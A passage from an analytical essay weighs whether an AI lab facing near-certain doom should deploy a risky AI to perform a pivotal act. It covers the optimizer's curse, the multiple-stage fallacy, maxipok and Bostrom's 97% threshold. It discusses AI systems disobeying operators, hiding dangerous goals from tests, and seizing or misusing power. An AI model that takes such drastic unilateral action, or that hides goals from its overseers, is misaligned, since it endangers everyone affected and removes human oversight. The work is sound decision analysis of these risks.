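The 2023 median of 5% comes closest to the quantity in the running example, since it has no such condition. It implies a 95% chance of avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment. This figure can matter even to someone who puts survival at 1% and thinks the median researcher is probably wrong. If the AI has a 5% chance of success whoever is right, they should wait if they think there is more than a 4.3% chance that the median researcher is right. If the AI's chance of success would be 60% were the median researcher right, the threshold is about 10%.

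A pessimist could reasonably discount the surveys, however. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Their estimates may be low partly because they haven't considered some of the arguments. But people who know those arguments well have often sought them out because they were already worried. Neither group is neutral, and there is no obvious way to correct for both kinds of selection.

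The wording of a question can affect the estimate even more than the choice of respondents. In a public survey connected with a forecasting tournament on existential risks, the median estimate fell from 5% to one in 15 million when researchers phrased the question differently. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of the organizers said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it was probably smaller among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and experienced forecasters are used to converting between probabilities and odds. Members of the public who have never thought about the question have no stable number in mind, and a laboratory's staff may not have one either.

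### The pessimist's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that he must be wrong about something, but argues that mistakes about a difficult project usually make it harder. He points out that if engineers misunderstand something fundamental about rockets, their first rocket will normally explode sooner than they feared, rather than fly exactly where they wanted on half the expected fuel. He expects most surprises in AI alignment to make the problem harder too.

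The comparison is less favorable to him when the people assessing a project are outsiders. They can notice a problem and miss its solution, which makes them too pessimistic. Someone studying spaceflight before anyone achieved it might have listed the heat of re-entry as fatal, without foreseeing that engineers would invent tiles to withstand it.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that most mistakes hide further dangers, correcting them can't lower the estimate much. An estimate of 1% survival can fall by at most one percentage point, but it can rise by 99. Suppose the argument for doom has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. Suppose also that correcting such an error would lower the chance of survival to zero nine times out of ten and raise it to 50% the other time. The estimate of default survival then rises from 1% to 1.4%, even though nine in ten errors were for the worse.

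The estimated chance of survival is still well short of 5%, so the pessimist's reply has some force. If an error that helps would give humanity even odds of survival, waiting is better only when the chance of such an error is above 8%. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a serious error, and thinks one in ten of those would help, puts the chance of a helpful error at only 1%. The pessimist can therefore accept the formula from *Probing the Improbable* and still favor the gamble.

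Several arguments can also support an extreme estimate better than one. If each of two independent arguments for doom has a 20% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 4% of the time. If the chance of survival is 50% when both are flawed and 1% otherwise, default survival is just under 3%, so the gamble remains better. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. Physicists expect any tiny black holes the collider might produce to evaporate. If they are wrong, collisions in space would already have produced black holes that consumed certain dense stars, and astronomers can see that those stars are still there.

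The difficulties Yudkowsky lists in *AGI Ruin* share assumptions, which weakens the reply he could make that solving one would leave the rest. Kraus observes that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to put humanity past the point of no return, without making clear why they expect one. If AI becomes dangerous gradually instead, several of the difficulties become less serious at once, so they can't count as independent reasons for doom.

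Extreme confidence is sometimes reasonable. The buyer of a lottery ticket can be far more than 99% sure of losing. Ord and colleagues, crediting Yudkowsky, similarly argue that nobody could run a lottery without being able to predict probabilities below one in a million. But lottery operators know exactly how the draw works and have seen thousands of draws. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a theory of rare disasters against smaller, more common ones. That would be of limited use here, because Yudkowsky expects the first lethal system to behave differently from everything people were able to test.

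The forum post *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* offers another defense, responding to a reviewer who accused Yudkowsky and Soares of overconfidence. It argues that he misunderstood their book, because their thesis is a claim about what would happen and they weren't arguing that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. The post also accepts that the difficulty of predicting AI counts against extreme confidence in either direction. This is a fair defense of the book, and a reader could support a ban on superintelligence at almost any level of confidence in its thesis. But evaluating the gamble in the running example requires a probability that is accurate to within a few percentage points.

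The rocket comparison also weakens the case for deploying an untested AI. If surprises usually make a new machine fail, they could also lower the laboratory's 5% estimate for deployment, and that estimate has more room to fall than the 1% estimate for the default.

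## Errors in the estimate of the gamble's success

The laboratory's 5% estimate is also likely to be too high because the laboratory would normally have estimated the chance of success of several plans and pursued the one with the highest estimate. Some of those estimates will be too high and some too low, and the plan with the highest estimate is more likely to be one that the laboratory has overrated. The estimate of default survival doesn't have this problem, because nobody chose the default for its high estimate.

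### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the everyday example of second dates, which tend to be less exciting than first dates. People usually arrange a second date only after a good first one, which was good partly because of luck.

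Suppose the laboratory has ten plans, each with a true 1% chance of success. If failure is always fatal, none is better than waiting. The laboratory doesn't know this and estimates each plan's chance separately, with an error whose standard deviation is 1 in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). About two-thirds of its estimates will then fall between 0.4% and 2.7%, which is reasonably accurate for something nobody has tried.

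The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54. A 1% chance has log odds of −4.60, so the best-looking plan will have estimated log odds of about −3.06, or a 4.5% chance. Nearly all of the running example's advantage over waiting could therefore come from selecting the plan with the highest estimate.

| Number of plans, each with a true 1% chance | Typical estimate for the best-looking plan | Chance that at least one estimate is 5% or more |
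|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 14% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 40% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 78% |

If the errors were twice as large, the best of ten plans would appear to have an 18% chance.

Selection can happen even if no laboratory compares two plans. Suppose ten laboratories each have one risky AI and honestly estimate its chance of success. The laboratory with the highest estimate will probably be the one that deploys, just as the bidder who most overvalues the prize often wins an auction.

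The effect is largest when the options are equally good, because then only errors separate their estimates. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports the average disappointment for three options with different gaps between their true values. It was 0.85 standard deviations with no gap, 0.54 with a gap of one standard deviation, and 0.07 with a gap of three. (The original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.) If one of the laboratory's plans is far better than the others, it will usually have the highest estimate, and that estimate will be about right.

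### Shrinking the estimate

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a view of how good such options usually are before anyone analyzes this one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper published a year after theirs, notes that both papers used this kind of correction. If the true log odds of the plans and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

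corrected log odds = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true log odds. The less reliable the estimates are, the closer the result is to the prior.

In the ten-plan example, every plan has the same true chance, so τ is zero and the corrected estimate for each plan is 1%. If the plans' true log odds vary as much as the errors do, w is one half, and an estimate of 5% shrinks to 2.3%. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty raises this to about 2.8%. The gamble is still better than waiting, but by less than two percentage points instead of four.

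The correction makes waiting the better choice only if the typical plan is worse than waiting. Suppose such plans typically have a 0.1% chance of success. With the same w, an estimate of 5% then shrinks to 0.7%, or about 0.9% after averaging, which is slightly below the default chance of survival.

Shrinking can also change which plan looks best. In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader imagines ten boxes of gold coins with a number written on each. One box is accurately marked 50. The number on each of the others is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. These nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but the highest number on them is 60. Someone who allowed for the dice would take the box marked 50 instead of the one marked 60.

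Anyone can work out how unreliable the numbers are with coins, but another reader of the post pointed out that it isn't obvious what prior to use in general. Nobody has attempted a pivotal act with a powerful AI, so there is no success rate to start from. A person who expects doom because they think nearly all powerful AI systems would be lethal should presumably choose a very low prior that this one is safe.

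A third reader suggested a more practical safeguard: examine the best-looking option hardest and try to show that it isn't as good as it seems. For the laboratory, this would mean giving its favorite plan to people who want to find the flaw. If they halved the error in the estimate and still got 5%, w would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the laboratory could trust most of what it saw.

### Three stages

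Another way to check the estimate is to list what has to go right. The AI must do what its operators ask, the pivotal act must then succeed, and the world must stay safe afterward. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares includes the last condition in his definition of a pivotal action. Besides stopping other AI systems, the action has to pass control to some process that can make the future go well. Burning every GPU would achieve little if people rebuilt the factories a few years later and carried on as before.

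If the three stages have a 30%, 50% and 50% chance of going well, each assuming that the earlier stages have gone well, the gamble has a 7.5% chance of success. The table shows how that figure changes when the chances of the stages change.

| Change | AI does what is asked | Act succeeds | World stays safe | Gamble success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| First stage 10 points lower | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
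| Second stage 10 points lower | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% |
| Third stage 10 points lower | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| All three 10 points lower | 20% | 40% | 40% | 3.2% |
| All three 10 points higher | 40% | 60% | 60% | 14.4% |
| All three halved | 15% | 25% | 25% | 0.9% |

An error of ten percentage points matters most in the first stage, because it is a third of 30% but only a fifth of 50%. The last row is the most worrying for the laboratory. If the laboratory has overestimated its chances by a factor of two at every stage, it believes the gamble has a 7.5% chance of success when waiting is slightly better.

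The second stage's chance of success is easy to overestimate. Someone who thinks a hostile AI could easily kill everyone may assume that an obedient one could just as easily protect everyone. Soares warns against this, because an AI that doesn't care about humanity can use cruder and more destructive methods. He also says that getting 90% of the way to a working design for a pivotal act would not save 90% of the world. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists obstacles that could slow an AI trying to seize power, including the need for computing power, physical experiments and secrecy. An AI carrying out a pivotal act would face many of them too.

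Breaking the estimate into stages also shows which failures are fatal. In a thousand attempts with the original figures, the AI disobeys in 700, the act fails in 150, and the world becomes unsafe again in 75. The remaining 75 succeed. Suppose only disobedience is fatal, and the other failures leave humanity with its default chance of survival. If that chance is 1%, overall survival rises only from 7.5% to 7.7%. If it is 9%, overall survival is 9.5%, so the gamble is worth taking even though its 7.5% chance of success is below the default 9%.

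People tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of steps will succeed. Psychologists found that most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing one once from a bag that is half red (a 50% chance). Similarly, the laboratory's staff might feel that their plan has a much better chance than 7.5% because each of its three stages seems achievable.

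### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has argued that estimates built up from stages tend to be too low. *The multiple stage fallacy* discusses the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and gave him about a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at about 74%.

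Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People update too little on the assumption that the earlier stages went well. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities that sound extreme, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. If each stage is given a 50% chance, the overall probability is 12.5% with three stages and 1.6% with six.

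Suppose that in 2015 Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of passing any given stage was then 50%, but his chance of passing all six was about 27%, because every stage depended on how strong a candidate he was. Once he had passed four, he was almost certainly a strong candidate and had an 81% chance of passing the other two.

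Even people who know about the problem can find it hard to avoid. Soares criticized Carlsmith's report, which used six stages to reach a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 (Carlsmith later raised this to more than 10%). Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% with three stages and 69% with six, and he suspected both were too low.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, found the same fault in a reviewer who had multiplied five stages to reach a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, but Harms thinks this isn't enough if a person then chooses a number that merely sounds reasonable. He imagines estimating the chance of surviving superintelligence year by year for a century. A 99% chance of survival each year, which sounds safe, implies a 63% chance of doom over the century.

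Pessimists can make the same mistake about the gamble by treating related problems as independent. In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional pessimist argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that developers can't get all of them right on the first attempt. If each had an independent 95% chance of going well, there would be only a 29% chance that all of them did. For a 90% chance overall, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. But the chances may be linked, since whatever makes an AI handle one change well may help it with the others.

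Multiplying the probabilities is correct, as a commenter on that dialogue points out. The estimate goes wrong when some of the stages are optional or when people don't properly imagine having passed the earlier ones. Carlsmith adds that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as the claim that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how much it requires. Yudkowsky had singled out for ridicule the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how such estimates perform before anyone called the method a fallacy.

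All three stages are almost necessary for the gamble to succeed. There may be a few other routes, such as an AI that ignores its instructions but protects people anyway, but multiplying the chances of only three stages won't make a likely success look hopeless. It is harder to estimate the chances of the second and third stages given that the first has gone well. An AI that does what its operators ask could help them carry out the act and keep the peace afterward. If that raises the later chances to 80% each, the gamble's chance of success rises from 7.5% to 19%. But the AI might be obedient only because it is fairly weak, which would make the act less likely to succeed. If the second stage's chance falls to 20% and the third's stays at its original estimate, the gamble's chance of success is 3%. Yudkowsky's argument that no AI is both safely weak and able to do the job makes the lower figure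 more plausible.

Soares also recommends breaking down the opposite outcome. For the AI to disobey, one might say, it must have a dangerous goal, the tests must miss it, and its operators must fail to correct it in time. If each has an 80% chance, the AI has a 51% chance of disobeying and a 49% chance of doing what it is asked, compared with the 30% assumed above. That alone would raise the estimate of the gamble's success to about 12%. If the two breakdowns differ this much, the laboratory doesn't yet have a reliable estimate.

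### Yudkowsky's discount on untested schemes

In his "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky imagines a reader with a clever scheme for saving the world. The reader argues that everyone is dead anyway if the scheme can't work, so people should act as if it can. The reader then restates this in terms of expected utility, saying that everything worth hoping for lies in the possible worlds where the scheme succeeds.

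Yudkowsky replies that people rarely make only one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true and may as well assume it is false. A scheme that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has at most a 0.8% chance of working, which is slightly worse than waiting in the running example. Yudkowsky is himself multiplying stages here, which is valid because the scheme needs all the assumptions to be true.

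He also makes an empirical claim about untested technology. He expects AI alignment to be even less forgiving than rocketry or computer security. In such a field, he says, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working actually has no chance, and even one that seems to him certain to work might have a 50% chance because of unexpected disasters.

He gives no formula for this discount, but a rough one shows how severe it is. If "certain" means 99%, cutting it to 50% divides the odds by 99. The same division would turn a 40% chance into 0.7% and the laboratory's 5% into about 0.05%. If "certain" means only 95%, the discount divides the odds by 19, and the 5% becomes about 0.3%. The laboratory's gamble is worse than a 1% default once its odds are divided by more than 5.2, so it is worse in both cases.

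Whether such a discount is justified depends on how often first attempts at difficult projects succeed compared with what their designers expected. Yudkowsky offers analogies instead of a record of such outcomes. The discount applies to first impressions, so a laboratory that has already lowered its estimate to allow for unforeseen problems shouldn't apply it in full. It also overlaps with the correction for the optimizer's curse, since a low prior for untested plans expresses the same pessimism.

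Yudkowsky also says that desperate schemes are usually harmful. He blames their inventors, who tend to dismiss objections by saying that otherwise everyone is doomed. If he is right, inventors can overrate their schemes by ignoring the reasons they would fail, which makes the optimizer's curse worse. This argument is weaker against a laboratory that has invited criticism and acted on it. The risk of harm also doesn't by itself settle whether to try a scheme when the chance of survival without it is 1%, because failure can destroy at most that 1% chance. But if the scheme's true chance of success is 0.1% and failure is fatal, trying it cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0.1%.

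His last objection is that desperate schemes take resources from more realistic work. He expects any surviving world to be one where people kept improving their poor chances and were ready to use unexpected good news. A scheme that takes people away from that work can be a mistake even if its failure does no direct damage. Suppose a harmless scheme has a 0.5% chance of success, and the same people could instead raise default survival from 1% to 2%. Pursuing the scheme gives a total chance of about 1.5%, compared with 2% for the other work, so they should do the other work. The comparison depends on how much the other work would achieve, which is an empirical question.

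## When survival probability and expected value disagree

Even someone who knew default survival and gamble success exactly would still have to decide what makes an outcome good or bad. The plan with the better chance of survival also has the higher expected value if every survival is equally good, every extinction is equally bad, and the date of extinction makes no difference. If V is the value of survival, E is the value of extinction and p is a plan's survival probability, the plan's expected value is

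pV + (1 − p)E = E + p(V − E)

When V and E are the same for every plan, and survival is better than extinction, a higher p always means a higher expected value. But E can differ between the two plans, because a failed gamble may kill people now who would otherwise have lived another ten years. V can differ too, because the world after a successful gamble may be better or worse than a world that survives without the gamble.

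### Maxipok and its critics

One reason to ignore the date of extinction is that the future could be enormously long. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers an advanced civilization that could settle the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies. By his most conservative estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay settlement by only years or decades. For a utilitarian who wants the largest possible total of well-being, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that humanity never gets there therefore justifies a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, the four points in the running example justify a delay of more than forty million years, and another ten years of life for the present population matters very little by comparison.

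Bostrom later offered a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This differs from maximizing survival because an existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and people can live through the second kind. They might live under an unending worldwide tyranny, or under an AI that keeps a few of them alive much as humans keep giant pandas. If three of the five planets that survive by deploying end up like that, deploying has a 2% chance of an OK outcome. Maxipok still favors it, because only one planet survives by default, which gives at most a 1% chance.

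*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, argues that maxipok can recommend the worse of two options. In its example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. A 99% chance of a future worth 100 without the government has an expected value of 99, compared with a certain 95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the government because it lowers the risk of extinction.

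Maxipok would be safe if nearly all likely futures were either very good or almost worthless, an assumption that the paper calls Dichotomy. The paper considers three arguments for it:

- Any society that is good enough might gradually become close to the best possible one. But an immortal dictator could find out what is morally valuable and not care.
- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that any reasonably happy one comes close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit to how bad a future can be, so bad futures could differ greatly from each other.
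- The best use of resources might be so much better than the others that nothing else matters by comparison. The paper is undecided about this, but points out that groups with different values could divide up space, and the future could then achieve any fraction of the best possible value.

In a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that presents the same case, one reader objected that a rule of thumb can't be false. Bostrom had written that maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". The reader thought critics should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. The reader also found a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible, in which most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would make the future less than a tenth as good. Such futures would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already take them into account.

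Another reader thought maxipok had a practical advantage because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. The reader warned that abandoning maxipok therefore leads toward "pivotal-acts territory". That may be true when survival is likely, but in the running example following maxipok would also mean taking a pivotal act, because the gamble raises the chance of an OK outcome.

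### The years before doom

The date of extinction matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people now alive. If the default catastrophe is ten years away, a gamble that fails today takes those ten years from everyone. In the formula below, T is the number of years until doom, and L is the number of years a person can expect to live if humanity survives. Waiting gives L years with probability d and T years otherwise, an average of dL + (1 − d)T. Deploying gives an average of sL if a failed gamble kills everyone at once. The gamble is therefore better when

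s − d > (1 − d)T / L

The left side is the gain in survival probability, and the right side is the expected loss of years as a fraction of a survivor's remaining life. The table shows how likely the gamble must be to succeed when the default chance of survival is 1%.

| Years until doom (T) | Survivors live 40 more years | Survivors live 250 more years | Survivors live 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
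| 1 | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 26% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 75% | 13% | 3.1% |

If doom is ten years away, a gamble with a 5% chance of success breaks even when survivors can expect about 250 more years of life. If they can expect only forty more years, roughly the present average, the same gamble is worthwhile only if doom is less than about nineteen months away.

These figures apply when doom arrives on a fixed date. If the danger is instead spread evenly over ten years, as in the earlier calculations about waiting, the hazard rate is so high that the average doomed planet lasts only about two years. The gamble then needs a 6.1% chance of success if survivors live forty more years, or 5% if they live about fifty-one. Two people who both put default survival at 1% can therefore disagree about the gamble because they expect the catastrophe at different times.

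Whether a failed gamble is fatal also matters more when counting years. With doom ten years away and forty years for survivors, waiting gives an average of 10.3 years, or 26% of what a survivor gets. The original break-even rule still works with 26% in place of the default survival probability. If half of failures are harmless, the gamble needs about a 15% chance of success instead of 26%. For someone who counts only survival, the required chance falls from 1% to 0.5%.

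The right value of L depends on what the AI does if the gamble succeeds. If it destroyed the world's GPUs and then shut down, people would have ordinary lifespans, so a 5% chance of success would give an average of two years of life, compared with 10.3 for waiting. If it went on to cure aging, the gamble could be much more attractive. If survivors have roughly a 15% chance of living 1,400 more years and otherwise live forty, their average is about 250, which is just enough for the 5% gamble to break even.

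### The 97% threshold

The figures of forty and 1,400 years come from Bostrom's 2026 paper. He gets forty from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. The 1,400 is roughly 1/0.0007, because healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year.

If x is the risk that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching at once beats never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives his 97% limit. A more general version also allows for the quality of life, q, and the annual risk of death, m. With 0 marking life without superintelligence and 1 marking life after a successful launch, the condition becomes

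x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Making life twice as good raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra years alone already put it close to 100%. Quality matters more when success adds fewer years. If success adds 20 years instead of 1,360, the same improvement raises the limit from 33% to 67%.

Near-certain doom cuts the model's baseline from forty years to an average of 10.3. In the running example, if nobody deploys the AI, people have a 99% chance of dying in ten years and a 1% chance of living out their forty. This raises the highest acceptable risk from 97.1% to about 99.3%, so the required chance of success falls from 2.9% to 0.7%. The table gives 1.7% because it assumes that people who survive by default also live 1,400 years. The forty-year baseline is still appropriate for a worldwide ban that works perfectly.

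Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also deals only with "mundane" considerations, setting aside matters such as the moral status of digital minds. These limits are easy to overlook. Clark (2026), for example, wrote in a heading introducing the paper in *Import AI 445* that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

An average over the whole population also hides conflicts between the old and the young. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If doom is ten years away, a person with five years left to live would probably die before it came. If success brings 1,400 years of life, the 5% gamble gives that person an average of seventy years instead of five. But if success only preserves ordinary lifespans, that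 person gains nothing from the gamble and has a 95% chance of losing those five years. A child with seventy years ahead would lose more years if the gamble failed, but could benefit if it worked.

A person might also doubt that such long lives are worth so much. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living much beyond it adds little. On that view, L would be no more than a few decades, and the gamble in the running example would not be worth taking unless doom were very close. He rejects the view because people's willingness to forgo extra years may reflect the illness and loneliness that now often come with old age. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

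### Objections to counting only the living

Many people care what happens to humanity after their own deaths. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on the present population very uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism. He also objects that Bostrom's paper mostly measures people's well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to a thousand, and he expects them to find the question absurd.

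In online comments on the paper, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences his calculation leaves out, such as wanting the world not to end. He said that concern for existing people might be one component of a more complex ethical view, and thought it worth working out separately what that component implies. Häggström anticipated such a defense and found it unsatisfactory. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if the remaining analysis may come too late. In a note added to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he had set aside the analysis of existential risk to limit the paper's length, and that it "might never get done".

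Concern for future generations can count for or against a gamble, depending on the alternative. One way to include this concern is to assume that people value humanity's continued existence as much as some number of extra years of their own lives. If the alternative is a ban that is certain to work, a gamble with a 5% chance of success and 1,400 years of life for survivors is the worse choice when that number exceeds about 32. If the alternative is a 99% chance of doom, raising the number makes the gamble more attractive, because the gamble is five times as likely to save humanity. Häggström's objection is therefore strongest when people have a reasonably safe way to wait.

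*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. The comparison assumes that the passengers are safe where they are. If the bridge under the taxi were about to collapse, a dangerous jump might be their best chance of surviving.

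The same paper discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately, because the risks add up. If each release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after thirty-five releases. The limit is little help in the running example, where the gamble has a 95% risk and waiting has a 99% risk, because a person with a 2% limit would reject both and still have to choose between them.

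Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would in effect prohibit superintelligence, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds it. This objection doesn't depend on the probabilities, because people can be entitled to refuse a risk even when accepting it would improve their odds. Near-certain doom complicates the objection, because waiting exposes people to the danger from other laboratories, which they haven't accepted either. But a laboratory that expects doom in ten years has time to explain its plan and ask for approval, so it can't cite the emergency as a reason not to.

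Another objection starts from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that, measured by life expectancy, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second deal morally reprehensible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. The reader concluded that anyone who rejects the second deal should reject the first as well.

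Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when launching would increase life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His more detailed models allow for other considerations, including people's aversion to risk. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if both score the same on some measure of consequences. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of survival also leads to very unequal results, which some people consider bad in itself.

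The difference between killing people and allowing progress is a better defense for a government that declines to ban AI than for a laboratory that switches on a system it expects to kill everyone. In the running example, the corresponding massacre would kill 95% of people and let the other 400 million live for 1,400 years. It gives the same average of seventy years as the gamble, but raises humanity's chance of survival to 100%, so anyone maximizing that chance would choose the massacre. A person who refuses either has a moral objection to killing that neither survival probability nor expected value includes.

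### Survival of poor quality

A laboratory that could destroy everyone else's computer chips could probably also rule over everyone else. Its success might save humanity and leave it in a permanent dictatorship. To separate the effect on survival from the effect on quality, *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the change in expected value into two parts. With default survival worth 1 and survival after the gamble worth q, the change from deploying is

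(s − d) × 1 + s × (q − 1)

The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, four percentage points in the running example. The second is the effect of a better or worse future on the planets that survive. If q is one half, the second part is a loss of 2.5 points, so the gamble is still better by 1.5 points. The gamble breaks even when q equals d/s, which is 20% here.

The world government in the paper's example was a mistake because it made a future that humanity was almost certain to have 5% worse, and raised the chance of survival by only one percentage point. In the running example, the gamble worsens a future that had only a 5% chance of happening, and it makes survival five times as likely. Maxipok is therefore less likely to mislead people who think doom is almost certain. If the chance of survival were 50% by default and 60% with the gamble, a future one-sixth worse would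 cancel the gain.

Counting years makes the quality requirement stricter. Suppose doom is ten years away and survivors live for 1,400 years under either plan. Waiting gives an average of 23.9 good years, and deploying gives an average of 70 years of quality q. Deploying breaks even when q is about 34%, compared with 20% when only the long-term outcome counts.

The comparison also depends on what default survival would be like. If humanity survives against odds of 99 to 1, something unexpected has probably happened. Governments might have cooperated far better than anyone predicted, which would be a hopeful sign. But a war or an economic collapse might have destroyed the technology needed to build AI, or a small group might have used AI to seize power and then stopped its rivals. The gamble's advocates therefore can't simply compare the dictatorship they might create with a free and prosperous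 world that survived by luck. If default survival is worth half as much as a good future, the two plans break even when survival after the gamble is worth 10% as much as a good future.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

An AI could also keep people alive in conditions so terrible that extinction would be better. This outcome counts as a success if we only count survivors, and as a failure no worse than extinction under maxipok. An expected-value calculation can include it as a negative value. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future is worth 1, and the terrible future is worth −B. If the gamble has a 5% chance of the good future and a 2% chance of the terrible one, its expected value is 5% − 2% × B. Waiting is worth 1% if it carries no risk of the terrible future. The gamble is therefore worse than waiting when B is greater than 2, meaning the terrible future is more than twice as bad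 as the good future is good.

If the chance of the terrible outcome were only 0.5%, that outcome would have to be more than eight times as bad as survival is good for the gamble to lower expected value. Many people would give up far more than eight days of happiness to avoid a day of torture. Such a person could reject the gamble even though it makes survival five times as likely.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no limit to how bad the future could be. Its example is a future solar system full of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering, and a technology that would either end civilization painlessly before then or make the number of sufferers ten times as large. The larger hell seems worse, no matter how bad the smaller one is. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, using the technology makes sense only when the chance of the larger hell is below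 10%. (The paper mistakenly attaches the 10% to the painless end.)

This has an alarming consequence if there is also an upper limit on how good a future can be. There are roughly 10²² star systems within humanity's reach. If a single happy solar system is already close to the limit, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a universe would then give human survival a negative expected value, so raising the odds of survival would be a mistake. The paper presents this as a difficulty for the idea of an upper limit, not as a recommendation of extinction. The reasoning also resembles a Pascal's mugging.

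One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who preferred to die could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten altruists. But prisoners of a dictator or a hostile AI might not be free to die, so the argument is weakest for the outcomes that would count most heavily against deploying a risky AI.

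Waiting may carry a similar risk, however, since other developers' AI systems could also trap people in a terrible future, so only the difference in risk counts. If waiting has a 1% chance of the terrible outcome and the gamble has a 2% chance, the gamble loses once that outcome is more than four times as bad as a good future is good. If both have a 2% chance, the risk cancels out and the gamble keeps its four-point advantage. The laboratory's AI could be more likely to cause a terrible future if its makers had partly succeeded in making it care about people, because an AI with a distorted version of human values might have a reason to keep people alive, while one with no interest in them might kill them.

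## Log odds, risk aversion and unknown probabilities

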